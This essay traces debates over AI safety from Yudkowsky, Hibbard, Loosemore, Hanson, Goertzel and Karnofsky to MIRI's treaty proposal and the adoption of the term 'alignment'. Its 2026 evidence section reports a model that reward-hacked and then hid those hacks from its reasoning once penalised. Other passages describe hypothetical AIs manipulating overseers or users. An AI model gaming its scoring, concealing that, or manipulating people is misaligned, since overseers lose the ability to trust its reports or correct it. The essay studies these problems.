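A *technical* failure happens when the code does not do what its author thinks it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each, and it correctly sorted all of the other 100. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

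Yudkowsky noted that the story may be apocryphal, as he could not find a first-hand report. It still explains well why a careful test can fail. The researchers rightly held back half their photos for testing, but those photos had the same flaw as the rest. Likewise, an AI's makers want to know how it will behave when it is strong, but they can test it only while it is weak.

### Hibbard's proposal

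Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, distrusted rules. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid robots to harm people, were too ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Because animals learn from pleasure and pain, he wanted to give machines an emotion to learn from, love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, as the source of their rewards and punishments. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and aim for that.

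Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person as a mother values each of her children, and to put its effort where the need was greatest. He also did not want it to crave human company, in case people preferred to be alone.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind learns what long-term happiness consists of, such as a loving family, enough food, freedom and a meaningful vocation. He gave the example of a baby, who loves its mother for milk and warmth, and later for much more. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll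 and a tape recording. But Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound. In terms of Yudkowsky's 2001 arithmetic, learning about families would improve the machine's beliefs about what makes people smile, but its supergoal would still be smiles.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had replaced the mannequins with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", and in the draft chapter he asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of neural network, that a superintelligence would read faces better than people do, and that he had changed his design in 2004. In the new version, one part learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another part learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness detected. Both keep learning as the world changes.

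Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the designs. He argued that nobody would tell a young AI that smileys don't count, because it could not yet fill the galaxy with them. Once it could, a few frantic frowns would carry little weight against them. He also argued that Hibbard could not rely on the AI to notice that its code was mistaken and hand it back, because "The AI *is* the code." Six days later he added that if the machine's reward is agreement, tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" would supply it as well as people would.

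Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

### Telling a smile from a picture of one

Both men tended to confuse two questions. The first is whether the machine can tell a smile from a picture of a smile, and the second is which of the two it is driven to produce.

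On whether it can tell, Yudkowsky's reply was that noticing a difference is not the same as sorting things as people would. Any computer can see that two photos differ, by comparing their pixels. No pixel, however, says which of them belongs under "smile". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, worked this out for black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pictures, and

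$$2^{\left(2^{65{,}536}\right)}$$

ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If the training examples are three human smiles and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, they fit a rule that counts molecular smileys as well as one that doesn't. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises. The right answer also depends on what the question is for: someone sorting paintings might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

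Hibbard had already given a good answer to this in June 2006. People agree almost unanimously about what is human, and they rely on such agreement whenever they talk. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for classifying things as people do will learn to do so, except in borderline cases where people also disagree. Yudkowsky's enormous number means that examples alone do not determine a rule, but it doesn't follow that a capable learner will pick a strange one. Children learn what a smile is even though the same number applies to them.

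Hibbard's reply doesn't answer another of Yudkowsky's arguments. Suppose the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong, it will "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". This machine recognises smiles perfectly, and its mistake, if it is one, lies in what it is driven to produce. The tank story was therefore a poor illustration. It is about a network that couldn't recognise tanks, so Hibbard could answer that a superintelligence would recognise anything. One reader of *Magical Categories* thought the smileys implausible and suggested that Yudkowsky should have imagined an AI that puts a contentment drug in the water supply. That example is better because it involves real smiles on living people.

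Hibbard came round on this point. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he conceded that his 2001 proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. (The title page of a later version gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute was by then, as one of his affiliations.) He also proposed a remedy. Write $u_t(x)$ for the value that people, as they are at time $t$, would put on a state of the world $x$. A machine that tries to make future people content maximises

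$$u_{\text{later}}(x_{\text{later}})$$

and it can do so by operating on their brains. Hibbard had it maximise

$$u_{\text{now}}(x_{\text{later}})$$

instead. The AI would build a model of each living person, show that simulated person round a simulated future, and ask for a rating between 0 and 1. Brain surgery would then gain it nothing unless people today approved of the result. This is close to what Yudkowsky had said about wireheading in 2001, that an AI judges possible futures by the goals it has now. It deals with the drug and the permanent smile, but it is a description of a goal, and someone would still have to produce a machine that had it.

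### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, thought the whole scenario was incoherent. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called Yudkowsky's machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He argued that any superintelligence would know its reasoning can go wrong, because abstract words are imprecise, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers could tell it that the plan to fill the galaxy with smileys was just such an error. The scenario only works if the machine answers "I don't care", and Loosemore thought no coherent mind could know it was fallible and behave as if it were infallible. He called the contrary assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and blamed it on an outdated picture of AI as a logic engine with a few explicit goals. He preferred systems, which he compared to human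 brains, where many weak constraints would shape every decision and no single goal could dominate.

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter replied that an AI can be humble about all its beliefs and still not doubt its goal, because a goal is not a belief. If its goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a set of training data, the AI can agree with its programmers that they meant something else without doubting its goal. This seems to answer the charge of incoherence. Loosemore expected any intelligent machine to treat its goals as possible mistakes. In 2001 Yudkowsky had also wanted this, but he thought programmers would have to design it in.

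Loosemore was more persuasive about safeguards. In 2011 Yudkowsky had considered an AI that asks its programmers whether it has understood them, and warned that it might rewire their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asked why it would do that *before* checking, if its instructions were to check first. Yudkowsky's warning applies only to an AI with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction, not to one instructed to ask before acting. Engineers would still need to make sure that the AI had acquired this instruction, and not merely learned to look as though it had.

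Rob Bensinger, commenting on *Magical Categories*, raised a different worry, that the first AI able to design a more intelligent successor might be too stupid to understand human values, and that by the time its successors did, it would be too late. Instead, language models could discuss human values fluently years before they could do much useful AI research.

### Evidence from 2026

Current models largely confirm Hibbard's view that a machine can tell the difference. A chatbot that accepts pictures can easily distinguish a smiling person from a yellow smiley, and can explain why somebody who asked for happiness would not want a drip or a mask. It is harder to say what models are driven to do, but some evidence comes from "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

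Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small training run that was not part of any product. At the start of training, the model's reasoning left out only 11.2% of its hacks. So in most cases the model could apparently tell a trick from an honest solution, and it used the trick anyway. Yudkowsky's argument needed a machine like this, which understands the difference and still produces the wrong thing, and Hibbard's charge of contradiction ruled it out.

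The penalty did not cure the model. Over the course of training, words to do with hacking became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of silent hacks rose to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent ones roughly quadrupled:

$$\frac{1.26 \times 0.364}{0.112} \approx 4.1$$

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. This is also a warning for Hibbard's 2004 design, which relies on people's reactions to correct the machine, because here the correction mostly changed what the model wrote about its hacks.

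These percentages are the share of hacks that were silent, not how often the model hacked, and they come from one run at one company. Gaming a score is also much less drastic than remaking the galaxy, and it does not show that a model has any lasting goal outside the task. Google's finished model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better. Dragan and Popa report that it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training and did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that gave it an incentive to.

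## Objections to the institute's programme and the change to "alignment"

Hibbard and Loosemore argued with Yudkowsky about how a well-meant AI might go wrong. Other critics doubted his plan for avoiding the danger, in which a small group would work out a theory of Friendliness and then build the first superintelligence or help someone else build it. Robin Hanson doubted that any small group could get so far ahead of the rest of the world. Ben Goertzel saw no good reason to think an AI built without such a theory would be deadly, and Holden Karnofsky thought the theory might make matters worse. The institute has since given up the plan, for reasons that only partly overlap with the critics'.

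### Hanson and the lone project

Hanson made his case in posts on *Overcoming Bias* in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected them with the replies. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. The company keeps its improvements to itself and uses them to make more, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

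He thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century years before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson questioned why a small team of AI minds should do better.

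Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The computer mouse made Engelbart's team quicker but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the system doing the redesigning. He also corrected Hanson's use of "unfriendly" to mean that one competitor dominates the rest. Yudkowsky used the word for a mind's final goals and behaviour, so a mind far stronger than all others could still be Friendly. Likewise, if Hanson is right and many AIs rise together, that doesn't tell us whether any of them cares about people.

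The recent pace of AI looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In a November 2026 report on how well models do the work of AI research, it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, which is a tenfold increase each year:

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

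AI is also speeding up AI research. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. But this figure measures output rather than progress, and the agents' ability is uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Wherever the agents are weak, the need for Hanson's thousands of small insights may still slow the whole process.

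Hanson has so far been right on the question of a single leader. The best evidence is an estimate from MIRI itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States stopped work alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Ideas leak, as Hanson expected. But a fixed lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. In early 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, so a six-month lead meant tasks 1.8 times as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks 3.2 times as long. If AI research keeps accelerating, a lead of a few months could become the sort of gap Yudkowsky had in mind.

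### Goertzel and the missing argument

The institute had helped fund Goertzel's open-source AI project, OpenCog, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research there. In October 2010 he attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without first proving it safe will very probably exterminate humanity. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the idea.

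Goertzel put the argument together himself, from four premises. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into something that doesn't respect them. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level. If a hard takeoff starts from an AI without proven Friendliness, it will probably end badly. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the first plausible, but he thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He expected a hard takeoff only after an AI had plainly matched a highly intelligent human, with gradual progress up to that point. He had no strong view on how a takeoff would end.

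He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. It would assume current physics, which scientists may revise, and it would need an exact definition of "safety", which nobody has. He suspected that any mind efficient enough to run on real computers would be partly unpredictable. He proposed instead to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, study their ethics by experiment, and only then decide whether to go on, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

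Readers on the forum LessWrong replied that he had misunderstood the point about fragility. They said the main worry was that programmers would fail to give an AI good values because they underestimate how complicated human values are, and that drift in those values was a lesser concern. This is a better premise than the one he rejected, but it leaves open how much of human morality an AI needs before people can live with it. Without an answer, the argument gives a reason for worry but not for near-certainty.

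AI companies have largely followed Goertzel's method of building systems, releasing them and studying what goes wrong. None of the early systems rapidly gained intelligence and killed everyone, as some of his readers had feared OpenCog would. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people with almost any skill can now find useful safety work, whereas they once had to be theorists or policy specialists. But the results of the experiments have not been very reassuring. Scher and colleagues list models that lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' best efforts.

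They also do not rely on the Scary Idea. They offer only "general intuitions" for why alignment is hard, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Goertzel had already granted that AI might wipe out humanity, so he could not dismiss this argument for lack of a proof. He would have to answer it by pointing to the harm done by waiting, as he had begun to do in 2010 when he wrote that advanced AI could cure diseases and that many people die each day.

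### Karnofsky and the tool

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors kept asking him about the institute. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. His main objections were to its programme, but he also had complaints about the organisation, which had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

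Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on a Friendly AI, even if it had a formal argument that the design would work and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He quoted Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, who had noted that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky added that the AI's model of the world might also be wrong, and that complex plans usually fail without feedback. The institute would have no chance to learn from a first attempt.

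He then proposed building a *tool* instead of an *agent*, which he considered safer. An agent works out which action would score best and carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. If the user dislikes the route, tricking her into taking it would serve no goal the program has. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked like this and that general AI probably could as well. A powerful tool could even help people design a safe agent, so he argued that an institute that tried to build an agent directly was choosing the more dangerous path. He also gave odds of over 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would eventually seem meaningless or unimportant.

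Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, largely accepted the criticism of its past competence and agreed that it had never written a clear answer to the point about tools. Yudkowsky (2012) answered it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. His best argument is about how a tool explains itself. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a search through billions of positions. A tool that proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer would be just as hard to check. Its designers will therefore want explanations that people can follow, and the program must choose what to tell them by predicting how they will react.

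A machine that only gives advice can still do harm if it chooses the advice for its effect. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but he denied that it would be easy to specify and thought that building one would take the same specialists as building a Friendly agent.

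He also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and trading programs buy shares without human approval. A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said he would first write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

Language models have followed the same path. In the early 2020s they had wide general knowledge but showed few signs of having their own goals, so they were closer to Karnofsky's tool than to anything the institute had expected. Companies then let them run code and work for hours unattended, because models are worth more when they can do a job instead of only describing it. The leading models now work as agents. Karnofsky was right that an AI can give advice without acting on it, but wrong to hope that people would normally use powerful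 AI this way.

He had considered this outcome. He wrote that if programmers launched agents to beat their rivals, they would not wait for a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. MIRI now holds much the same view.

### From building an AI to stopping one

*Creating Friendly AI* had opposed both regulation and "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop a technology at all. In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky compared strategies by how many people had to cooperate. He thought strategies that needed everyone to cooperate were unworkable, and that those that needed most people to cooperate would take decades of campaigning. He preferred a *local* strategy, in which one capable group builds the first powerful AI and makes it Friendly. The plan relied on the leap that Hanson doubted, because a Friendly AI that came first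 but gained no lasting lead could not protect anyone from the next project.

The institute took the plan seriously but was far from carrying it out. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), it described part of its work as laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI team "in the future". In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant worried that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", very different from anything people would design with safety in mind from the start. If so, a theory about cleaner designs would be of little use to whoever got there first.

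That guess was roughly correct, and MIRI's research did not catch up. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main line of unpublished work had largely failed, and from 2023 it prioritised policy and public communication over research.

MIRI now wants a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, who work there. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Below $10^{22}$ operations anyone could train freely, between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ they would need approval and monitoring, and above $10^{24}$ training would be illegal. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent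 of 16 advanced Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

The change was partly technical. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected engineers to write an AI's goals. Training now produces hundreds of billions of numbers, and, as the proposal points out, nobody can adjust them by hand to give the machine a chosen goal. Training on this scale also makes a ban easier to enforce. Nobody could have policed the small team with a brilliant design that Yudkowsky used to imagine, but frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Hibbard had expected such large machines in 2003, when he asked for a government agency to monitor them.

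One of Yudkowsky's beliefs has hardly changed since 2003, when he told Hibbard that it was pointless to fight over an AI's values before anyone knew how to instil them. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that it "doesn't matter" whether good or bad people build superintelligence, since nobody knows how to give it the right preferences. In 2003, though, he still hoped to learn how before anyone else built superintelligence.

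Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the old plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. A small team could never have been confident enough to switch its machine on, he says, so it would either have stopped at the last step, making the plan pointless, or gone ahead recklessly. He also objects that the team was relying on its own disputed philosophy, and that success would have given a handful of people power over a world that had not agreed to it. He adds that the plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and drew attention away from calls for a pause. He would have preferred to enhance human intelligence first.

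In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that any project to build superintelligence would have most of these faults, so listing them does not help unless a better option exists. He also doubted that the plan had started a race, guessing that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail. He thought Yudkowsky's talks and introductions had probably done more to speed up AI, but that Yudkowsky could have done both without planning to build anything. Another commenter remembered MIRI's aims as mostly research and persuasion. After a similar objection, Dai changed "take over the world" to "world-altering" in his post.

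Byrnes's point about alternatives seems right, and it means the case against the old plan depends on whether a halt is possible. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet. They also think a treaty would need to cover every country, because if only America and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Yudkowsky had despaired of such cooperation in 2008. Time is also a problem because the treaty is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI had an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. However, Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

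### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

By the time MIRI asked governments for a halt, it had long stopped calling the problem Friendly AI. The name had never been popular. Some people on LessWrong thought that "Friendliness" sounded silly and that "safe" left out the benefits, since an AI can be safe just by being weak. Suggested replacements included "optimal AI" and "normative AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used "the control problem". That term suggests restraining a machine with different goals, whereas Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 for building one that would not need restraint.

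People at MIRI recall that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, suggested "alignment" to them in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as the name of the problem. Asked about this at an event years later, Russell said he had not coined the term. MIRI's drafts are firmer evidence of the timing. Its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. One staff member recalls that MIRI shortened Russell's "value alignment" because teaching a machine human values is only part of the problem.

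The word "alignment" spread quickly among researchers. Yudkowsky was slower to drop the old term, and still wrote "Unfriendly AI" in the 2016 exchange that Caplan reprinted. In 2018 the Alignment Forum opened as a site for technical discussion, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought the term to general readers. The old terms are now used mostly by veterans of the debate. Byrnes, for example, wrote in late 2025 that geniuses had done more for "UFAI" than for "FAI".

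"Alignment" avoids the suggestion that a dangerous machine must be hostile, and it sounds natural when applied to a weak system, such as a chatbot that ignores its instructions. But it drops the requirement that a Friendly AI benefit people and not harm them, whoever built it. An aligned AI only has to match something, and the word does not specify what. In 2014, a MIRI draft described AI "aligned with the intentions of its programmers", while the finished agenda was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant could meet the first description but not the second.
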